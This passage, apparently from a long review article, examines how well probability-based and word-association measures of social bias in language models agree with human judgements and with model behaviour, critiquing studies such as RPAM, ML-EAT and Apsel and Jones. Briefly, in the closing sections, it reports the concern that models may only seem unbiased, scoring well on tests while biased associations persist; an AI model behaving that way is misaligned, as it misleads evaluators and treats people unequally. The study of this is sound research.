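Earlier methods did worse on GPT-2. CEAT gave negative results on several tests, which Guo and Caliskan attributed to words that often occur in contexts that contradict the stereotype. Hodel and colleagues also compared RPAM with the results Tan and Celis reported in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, and with *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), a more recent cosine method. VAST subtracts the average vector and removes the few directions that dominate GPT-2's vectors before computing cosines.

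To compare RPAM with VAST, Hodel and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported associations that are real) with recall (the share of real associations that the method reports). RPAM scored 1.0 and VAST 0.82. But every one of the ten tests has a positive expected answer, so a method can't report a false positive. Precision is always 1, and F1 depends only on recall R:

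$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

VAST's score of 0.82 therefore corresponds to seven correct tests out of ten. A method that always answered "positive" would get a perfect score of 1.0. Flipping a coin would give five correct answers out of ten on average, which corresponds to a score of 0.67, but Hodel and colleagues give 0.5 as the score of a random classifier.

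RPAM's result is still meaningful. Swapping the flowers with the insects reverses the sign of d, so RPAM can't return a positive number for every input. If the ten tests were independent and each was equally likely to come out positive or negative, all ten would be positive by chance once in 1,024 attempts. The real chance is higher because several tests share word lists, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

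A more realistic worry is that another factor, such as word frequency, could produce the expected result in several tests. The European American names (Brad, Emily) and the young people's names (Michelle, Eric) are probably more common in web text than the names on the opposing lists (Lakisha, Wilbert). A method that rated common names as more pleasant would match the human associations in three race tests and the age test without measuring those associations.

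Null tests, which check that a method finds no association where none is expected, would help expose such errors, but Hodel and colleagues didn't include any. *Mind Your Bias* included validation tests like the one with flowers and insects, which check that a method can find an association that exists. For a null test, a researcher could, for example, compare common and rare names from a single group. A large d would show how much frequency contributes by itself.

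Random splits of one list are useful too, because small lists produce large effect sizes by chance. With eight words in each half, d has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when there is no real difference, so about one split in nine would reach a d of 0.8 in either direction.

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a stricter null test for embeddings. The test applies a random rotation to the name vectors but not to the other words' vectors, which destroys any alignment between names and words. It then repeats the search for associations. The real associations must be stronger than those found after rotation, and a correction limits the rate of false discoveries across hundreds of tests. Next-token scores have no vectors to rotate, but a researcher could instead replace the pleasant and unpleasant words with random words of similar frequency.

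*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The proof concerns word embeddings, and null tests would show whether a version of WEAT that uses probabilities has a similar problem.

### When both groups lean the same way

Even a correct effect size can be misleading. A positive d means that X leans further towards A than Y does, which can happen when both groups lean towards A. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, therefore calculated a separate effect size for each target group T:

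$$d_T = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\, u(T,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\, u(T,b)}{\text{SD}_{x \in A \cup B}\, u(T,x)}$$

Here u(T,x) is the average cosine between the attribute word x and the words in group T. A positive value means the group leans towards A, regardless of the other group. The table gives some of their results for GloVe, with asterisks marking significant values.

| Test | d for the comparison | First group alone | Second group alone |
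|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| European/African American names (32 each), pleasant/unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Maths/arts, male/female words | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |
| Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |

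In the age test, young and old people's names both lean clearly towards pleasant words, so the result of 1.21 doesn't mean that old people's names lean towards unpleasant ones. In the career test, only the women's names lean significantly, towards family. Of all ten tests, only the two comparing flowers with insects and instruments with weapons have groups that lean significantly in opposite directions, and neither is a social test.

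The African American names had average cosines close to zero with both pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues think the names appeared too rarely near those words in the training text. If so, the large d partly reflects missing data about one group rather than hostile text about it.

Separate scores can also show when a change in d matters less than it seems to. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on pictures of White and Black people. Putting "a picture that brings to mind" in front of the attribute words changed d from 1.05 to −1.20. CLIP associated the pictures of both groups more with unpleasant words with and without the phrase, but the phrase changed which group had the stronger association.

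In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosines were all between 0.97 and 0.99, only four of the ten effect sizes were positive, and the one significant result was opposite to the human pattern. In GPT-2 XL, most effect sizes were large and significant in the expected direction. Hodel and colleagues made their main comparison on the smallest GPT-2, which puts uncorrected cosine at a disadvantage.

An RPAM effect size also doesn't show whether each group leans towards pleasant or unpleasant words on its own. Separate scores for each group are harder to interpret with next-token probabilities, because common pleasant words can make every name appear to lean towards pleasantness unless a researcher corrects for the words' prior probabilities.

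### Ratings of words and film reviews

Hodel and colleagues give more weight to their second experiment, which compares scores with human ratings of word similarity, the pleasantness of single words, and the average pleasantness of groups of five randomly chosen words. With the template intended for each task, rank correlations ranged from 0.57 (word similarity on GPT-2) to 0.79 (five-word groups on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B).

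A fourth task used phrases from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. Hodel and colleagues removed 16 positive phrases to leave 428 of each kind, and classified the half with the higher pleasantness scores as positive. F1 was between 0.71 and 0.73. Because half the phrases were positive and half were classified as positive, F1 equals accuracy here. RPAM therefore classified about 72% of the phrases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting at the median tests only whether positive phrases tend to score higher than negative ones, so a method that gave every phrase a pleasant score could still do well.

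The word list for pleasantness is also fairly easy. According to Wolfe and Caliskan, it consists mostly of very pleasant and very unpleasant words, and VAST usually scored higher on it than on two larger lists. Pleasantness itself may also be easier to measure than other qualities. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal vectors with ratings of 44,728 words and found a correlation of 0.71 for pleasantness but only 0.23 for arousal (how calming or exciting a word is). RPAM's agreement on pleasantness is therefore weak evidence that it would measure other qualities, such as competence, equally well.

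On GPT-2, Hodel and colleagues report higher correlations than VAST in three of four comparisons.

| Human ratings | RPAM, list template | RPAM, quotation template | VAST, as Hodel and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (rank correlation) | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Pleasantness of one word (Pearson correlation) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The exception is word similarity with the list template. The pleasantness comparison is also less favourable to RPAM than it looks, because VAST's 0.76 comes from GPT-2's last layer, whereas its 0.66 for similarity comes from layer 8. Wolfe and Caliskan report 0.87 for pleasantness in layer 8, apparently on the same word list, which is higher than either RPAM result.

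That figure has an advantage because it comes from layer 8, which agreed best with the human ratings. But Hodel and colleagues also used human ratings to tune their templates on GPT-2. When both methods have this help, they look about equally good on pleasantness. RPAM's clearer advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a layer or repairing the vectors.

The age and size of the models also limit this evidence. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the two Mistral models from 2023. Hodel and colleagues tested three further models, all small or old, and the results varied. On a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, the list template's correlation with word similarity was only 0.45. Jacobs and Grobol found that a model's size, how much it was trained and whether duplicate text was removed from its training data all affected how well its probabilities matched people's sentence completions. Correlations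 for a model released in 2026 may therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Free associations from four regions

In free association, people supply words themselves instead of rating words that a researcher has picked. Their responses capture more than how common words are. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026), these responses correlated more strongly with how quickly people recognise words than word frequency did.

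In *From Word to World*, Dai and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with Small World of Words answers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. They used 881 cue words that exist in both English and Chinese. For each cue and region, they ranked people's answers from most to least common and cut the four lists to the length of the shortest, about 14 words on average. They then checked which of these words were among the model's K most probable associations. Their measure, position-weighted recall, gives the most common human answer a weight of 1, the second a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on:

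$$\text{recall at } K = \frac{\text{total weight of the human answers in the model's top } K}{\text{total weight of all } N \text{ human answers}}$$

Suppose people's answers to "red" are "blood", "colour" and "rose", in that order, and the model's top K words include "blood" and "rose" but not "colour". The recall is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 73%. With a list of 14 words, the highest possible recall at K = 3 is 56%, because at most three words can match.

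The table gives the results for the unmodified models. The number of respondents per cue follows from the totals that Dai and colleagues report.

| Region | Respondents per cue | Llama, K = 3 | Llama, K = 20 | Qwen, K = 3 | Qwen, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 12.4% | 42.5% | 15.2% | 35.9% |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 10.7% | 35.9% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
| Oceania | 8 | 9.5% | 33.7% | 11.9% | 28.4% |
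| China | 37 | 7.3% | 24.0% | 8.6% | 24.1% |

Both models matched American answers best, followed by British, Oceanian and Chinese ones. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a cultural bias towards the United States. Among the three English-speaking regions, though, agreement also rises with sample size. Nine people giving up to three answers each produce at most 27 answers, so many words on a 14-word British list probably came from only one person each. A second group of nine British people would not reproduce such a list very well either. Cutting the lists to equal length doesn't remove the problem, because the American list still contains the most common answers of 59 people. The German norms, by comparison, have at least 55 participants per cue.

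A simple check would be to draw nine Americans at random for each cue and recompute the recall. If recall fell to the British level, there would be no sign of a preference for American associations over British ones. Comparing one half of the American respondents with the other would also show how high a recall a model could reasonably reach.

Language might explain why China ranked last, but sample size can't, since China had about four times as many respondents per cue as the United Kingdom. Dai and colleagues used Chinese prompts for the Chinese data, then tested the effect of language by translating the prompts and words into English. At K = 20, recall fell from 24.1% to 15.3% for Qwen and barely changed for Llama. They concluded that the gap between regions is cultural rather than linguistic. The test shows that switching to English doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out language as a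 cause, because translation adds its own errors and a model with weaker Chinese would do worse on Chinese associations even without any cultural preference.

The prompt also affected the ranking. When Dai and colleagues told the models to answer as a person from the region and to give the associated words directly, Llama's recall at K = 20 for American answers rose from 42.5% to 61.0%. Qwen's recall for Chinese answers rose from 24.1% to 42.8%, above its results for the United Kingdom (39.9%) and Oceania (37.6%). Qwen had evidently learned many Chinese associations that the plain prompt did not elicit, so low recall with one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks the associations.

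## Agreement with what models write and decide

A score that agrees with human ratings may still not predict a model's behaviour. A model could link "nurse" with women, as people do, and still write balanced stories about nurses. By definition, the score predicts the model's next word after the test's own prompt, because it is computed from the probabilities that determine that word. It is unclear whether the score also predicts responses to other prompts, such as a request for a story or for advice on whom to hire.

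### Ratings and labels

The most favourable evidence comes from a third experiment by Hodel and colleagues, who compared RPAM's pleasantness scores with outputs from the same models. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of the 399 words that students had rated, using a prompt adapted from the students' instructions. Mistral-7B labelled phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The original GPT-2 can't follow such instructions, so the researchers used a medium-sized version already fine-tuned to label film reviews.

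| Model and task | Measure | RPAM and the model's output | Human judgements and the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, rating words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, labelling phrases | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, labelling phrases | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Hodel and colleagues included the last column to check that the models did their tasks properly, but it is also a useful benchmark for RPAM. In the first two rows, human judgements predicted the model's answers better than a score computed from the model's own probabilities did. Much of RPAM's success could therefore come from associations that people and models share, such as "love" with pleasant and "murder" with unpleasant.

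A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once human ratings are taken out. With s for the RPAM scores, m for the model's ratings and h for the human ratings, it is

$$r_{sm \cdot h} = \frac{r_{sm} - r_{sh}\,r_{mh}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sh}^2)(1 - r_{mh}^2)}}$$

For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation between RPAM and the human ratings was 0.71, so the result is (0.73 − 0.71 × 0.89) / 0.32, or about 0.3. RPAM seems to contain some information about this model that the human ratings lack, but far less than 0.73 suggests.

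For GPT-2, the researchers computed RPAM on the model they had fine-tuned on labelled phrases from the same collection of reviews. That training probably made the contrast between positive and negative unusually prominent in the model's probabilities, so the 0.92 may not apply to a model without it.

None of this material is about social groups, and every output is a single number or label. Hodel and colleagues chose this material because, unlike the WEAT lists, it can be compared word by word and phrase by phrase. They also credit normalisation for the link with behaviour, but they tested only its effect on agreement with human ratings.

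### Stories, personas and language exercises

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, looked at longer and more realistic outputs. They also ran standard tests of gender stereotypes about jobs on seven chat-tuned models. One test is a next-token score whose prompt is an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". The score adds up the probabilities of male words such as "he" and "boy", does the same for female words such as "she" and "girl", and rescales the two totals to sum to one. Another test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with a question about who "he" refers to, and compares the probabilities of the two occupations.

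Lum and colleagues then had the same models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, short profiles of imaginary software users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. They used the same 40 occupations and measured gender bias in the texts. The least biased model on a standard test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than chance, or about one time in seven with seven models. In the version published a year later, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) concluded more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias.

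This doesn't contradict the RPAM result, because Hodel and colleagues compared words within one model, while Lum and colleagues compared whole models. A score could correctly show that a model links nursing with women more strongly than it links engineering with women, yet fail to show whether that gap is larger than another model's.

The evidence against next-token scores is also weaker than it looks. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relationship. The template "Accountant is" is a poor one because it lacks an article and few of the gendered words fit after it. Rescaling hides how little probability those words get in total.

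A better template would not fully solve the problem, though, because bias on the three realistic tasks was largely uncorrelated too. This limits what any single score can do. If three outcomes are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of a score's correlations with them cannot add up to more than one:

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2 \le 1$$

A score that predicted all three equally well could therefore have a correlation of at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each. So no general measure of gender bias, whether it used probabilities or generated text, could rank models reliably for stories, profiles and language exercises at once. Lum and colleagues recommend a separate evaluation for each use, which follows if the tasks are this unrelated, though seven models are too few to be sure that they are.

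*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) compared the gender associations of 470 first names with occupation predictions within each of four open-weight models. The researchers asked the models whether each name was male or female and compared the next-token probabilities of the two words. These probabilities correlated with the actual share of women among people with the name, as did a measure of how feminine the name's internal vector was. The researchers then swapped the names in biographies and asked the models to predict the person's occupation. The models identified female-dominated jobs correctly more often when the name was feminine, and male-dominated jobs when it was masculine. But the vectors' femininity had only a limited correlation with these effects, and An and colleagues consider this measure hard to use for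 detecting bias reliably.

### The same prompt with probabilities and with generated text

Lum and colleagues changed the prompt and the kind of output at the same time. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared measurements that were much more alike. They studied misgendering, measured mainly by whether a model uses the wrong pronoun for someone. In one of their three datasets, the text states a person's pronouns, such as "xe/xem/xyrs" for Aamari, and then gives a sentence about that person with a pronoun missing.

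In the probability version, the researchers filled the gap with a form of "he", "she", "they" or "xe" and checked which made the whole text most probable. In the generation version, they stopped the text before the gap, let the model continue and counted the first pronoun it wrote. Across six decoder-only models, the two versions gave different verdicts in 20.2% of cases overall and 24.2% of cases for "xe".

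The two versions' verdicts agreed in about 80% of cases, but on the dataset with stated pronouns, the correlation between them was close to zero for almost every model and pronoun. Both figures can be true when most answers are correct. If each version finds the correct pronoun in 90% of cases and the errors are unrelated, the two still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, even though errors in one don't help predict errors in the other.

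On another dataset, the correlations were much higher, between 0.40 and 0.76. Here the researchers reversed the procedure and made the templates from generated text. The model continued a sentence about, say, an actor called Jaime who uses "they", and the researchers turned a pronoun in the continuation into the gap. They therefore measured probabilities at a point the model had reached in its own writing. Subramonian and colleagues suspect that models would rarely write sentences like the templates in the first dataset. An association test could likewise take its templates from texts the model has written for the task of interest.

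Random sampling also lowers the agreement. If the correct pronoun has a probability of 70%, the probability version always counts the case as correct, but the model writes something else in 30% of its continuations. Subramonian and colleagues generated five continuations per prompt, which often differed, but used only one to calculate agreement. Comparing the probability with the share of correct pronouns over many continuations would be fairer.

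They also read 2,400 of the generated texts themselves. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. Some called a person named Elizabeth a girl even though the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him". A test that compares only a fixed set of pronouns misses both behaviours. A test with fixed lists of pleasant and unpleasant words could also miss an insult or an evasion that isn't on its lists. But misgendering is partly a failure to use information in the prompt, so these results are only indirect evidence about word associations.

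### A rival measure that is closer to real use

If probabilities are too far from real use, a more realistic task might measure bias better. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) tested textual entailment as an alternative in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*. In this task, a model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "James is queer" neither implies nor contradicts "James is a danger to children", so a model that finds an implication has applied a stereotype.

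The stereotypes came from a survey of LGBTQ+ people, and an existing test measured them with token probabilities. Its score is how often a stereotype gets a higher probability for the minority group than for a majority group, so the ideal is 50%. Felkner and colleagues wrote 38,144 entailment items about the same stereotypes and trained nine models, including three sizes of GPT-2, to do the entailment task. Their simplest entailment score is the share of items in which the model assigns the implication a higher probability for the minority group.

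They applied both measures to the original models and to versions with extra training meant to reduce bias. The table shows the effect of training GPT-2 on Twitter posts from the LGBTQ+ community.

| Model | Token probability, before → after | Entailment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.3% → 45.1% | 57.9% → 56.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8% → 38.7% | 59.9% → 72.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.2% → 36.7% | 60.5% → 48.3% |

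The training reversed GPT-2 Medium's bias on the probability measure but made it worse on the entailment measure. Across all nine GPT-2 models, including the versions trained on news, the correlation between the two scores is practically zero.

The entailment scores are the more realistic measure, but they depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment judgements into a bias score, such as requiring a probability above 50% or subtracting the probability of a contradiction. Of the 28 pairs of these scores, only five had an R² above 0.5, and in two of those pairs the formulas were nearly identical.

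Both measures also depended on wording, the probabilities more on the word for the majority group ("straight", "cisgender" or "cis") and the entailment judgements more on the wording of the stereotype. Only the entailment judgements showed that stereotypes about drug use, and about being unnatural or abnormal, persisted in models that otherwise seemed less biased after the extra training. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither measure is better in all cases and recommend using both alongside tests of the final application. All nine models are small and old, and the extra training for entailment may have changed their associations.

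### Associations that answers don't reveal

A probability score can disagree with generated text without being faulty, and the disagreement can be useful. A chat-tuned model may have learned to avoid offensive answers while the associations behind them persist, and those associations could affect its behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured associations of this kind with a method that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published in 2024. The prompt quotes someone speaking in African American English or Standard American English and never mentions race. It then ends with words such as "He is", and the researchers look up the probabilities of personality traits. For n pairs of texts with the same meaning, where x_i is in African American English and y_i is in Standard American English, the score of trait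 t is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the first text and 0.1% after the second. The log ratio is log 2, or 0.69, so the trait is more strongly linked with African American English. The trait's general frequency cancels in this ratio. Barnhart and colleagues averaged the scores over several prompts. To measure openly racial associations, they replaced the dialect samples with words such as "Black" and "White".

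They then trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of better and worse answers, using a public dataset meant to make models helpful and harmless. They used DPO and ORPO, which learn from the pairs directly, and RLOO, which uses a second model to score new answers. Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. The associations with explicit racial labels changed more easily.

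With DPO, trait scores for the paired dialect texts rose by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so almost every trait moved by about the same amount and the pattern across traits stayed the same. With explicit labels, scores fell by an average of 0.365, with a standard deviation of 0.232, so some traits moved much more than others. Changes were smaller when the researchers first trained the model on ordinary instructions and answers.

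Barnhart and colleagues also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own chat-tuned version, which has had far more training of this kind. Its dialect scores varied less with how favourable a trait was, but nearly all of them were negative. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias, because it links most traits with Standard American English. A simpler explanation may be that trait words in general are less likely after African American English, perhaps because the model more often continues with a verb such as "going". The scores are not rescaled over the list of traits, so this would lower them all by a similar amount. Candidate-set normalisation would remove such a shift and show whether any difference between the traits remains.

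The study is also limited because the researchers trained only small add-on weights instead of the full model, and used training data that was not designed to reduce dialect bias. They measured only probabilities, not whether the remaining associations affect decisions. Hofmann and colleagues reported that dialect prejudice predicts models' decisions about people's jobs and criminality. If that holds for current models, a company could make a chatbot's answers about race look fair while the chatbot still treats dialect speakers unequally.

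### Word-association prompts for closed models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used a test that needs only the model's written answer, so it also works on models that don't return probabilities. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. If N(Julia, family) is the number of family words that got the name "Julia", the score is

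$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia, family})}{N(\text{Julia, all})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben, career})}{N(\text{Ben, all})} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. If a model pairs "Julia" with seven words, three of them about family, and "Ben" with seven words, six of them about careers, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

Bai and colleagues tested eight chat-tuned models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had given the cautious answer to 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias benchmark, yet in one word-association answer it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The models refused about 20% of the prompts asking for a decision about people but none of the word-association prompts.

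In the decision prompts, the model invents two people and assigns them roles. For example, GPT-4 described a couple called Julia and Ben and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. To see whether the associations predicted such decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 the association task and the decision task in a single prompt. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for the association score was 0.986, so an increase of one point multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. If a stereotyped decision had a 50% probability at a score of 0, it would have a probability of about 73% at a score of 1.

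This is a sizeable link on social material, which the RPAM experiment lacked. But GPT-4 had already written its list of associations when it made the decision. If it had just paired "Ben" with "management", it may have repeated the pairing because it was already in its own text. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that they could match each association score with one decision. Running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing averages for each stereotype would remove the risk of copying.

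They acknowledge that the decision task closely mirrors the association test, which makes it less representative of ordinary use. The link may also depend on forcing the model to choose between two people. When GPT-4 was asked a yes-or-no question about one person, its decisions were less biased, and it usually approved of female students studying science. This difference matters when applying the test to hiring, because some systems compare candidates directly and others assess them one at a time.

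A written choice also contains less information than a probability. A model may write "Ben" for "office" every time, whether it gives "Ben" a slightly higher probability than the other name or a much higher one. The prompt also shows both names and the whole word list together, so a model can more easily recognise it as a test of stereotypes than a prompt like RPAM's, which shows one target word at a time.

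### Associations before and after reasoning

A next-token score is measured at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests whether reasoning changes the result, using the word-association prompts of Bai and colleagues. It tests 15 stereotypes 50 times each, with and without reasoning.

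| Models | Mean bias without reasoning | Mean bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning reduced the score by about two-thirds for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference for the other two. The Anthropic comparison is cleaner than the OpenAI one because it used the same Claude model with reasoning on and off, whereas the OpenAI one used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so the researchers asked it to think step by step.

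Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore" to find out whether reasoning weakens associations in general. People rate both words as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near unpleasant words (damage, illness) and "restore" near pleasant ones (peace, health). Without reasoning, the models on average made the expected associations, and reasoning did not significantly change them. The reduction therefore seems specific to social stereotypes. It was largest for race and guilt. It was absent for skin tone, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

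Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from safety training, which covers stereotypes but not the associations of a word like "cause". They caution that the models may only have learned to score better on this kind of task and could still be biased elsewhere. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning text, which might help distinguish these explanations.

For a model that reasons, the probability of a final answer is an average over everything it might write first. If r stands for one possible reasoning text,

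$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

An ordinary next-token score leaves out the reasoning text r. With an open-weight model, a researcher could estimate the full sum by generating, say, 50 reasoning texts and averaging the candidates' probabilities after each one. The difference between this average and the ordinary score would measure how much the reasoning changes the association for that prompt.
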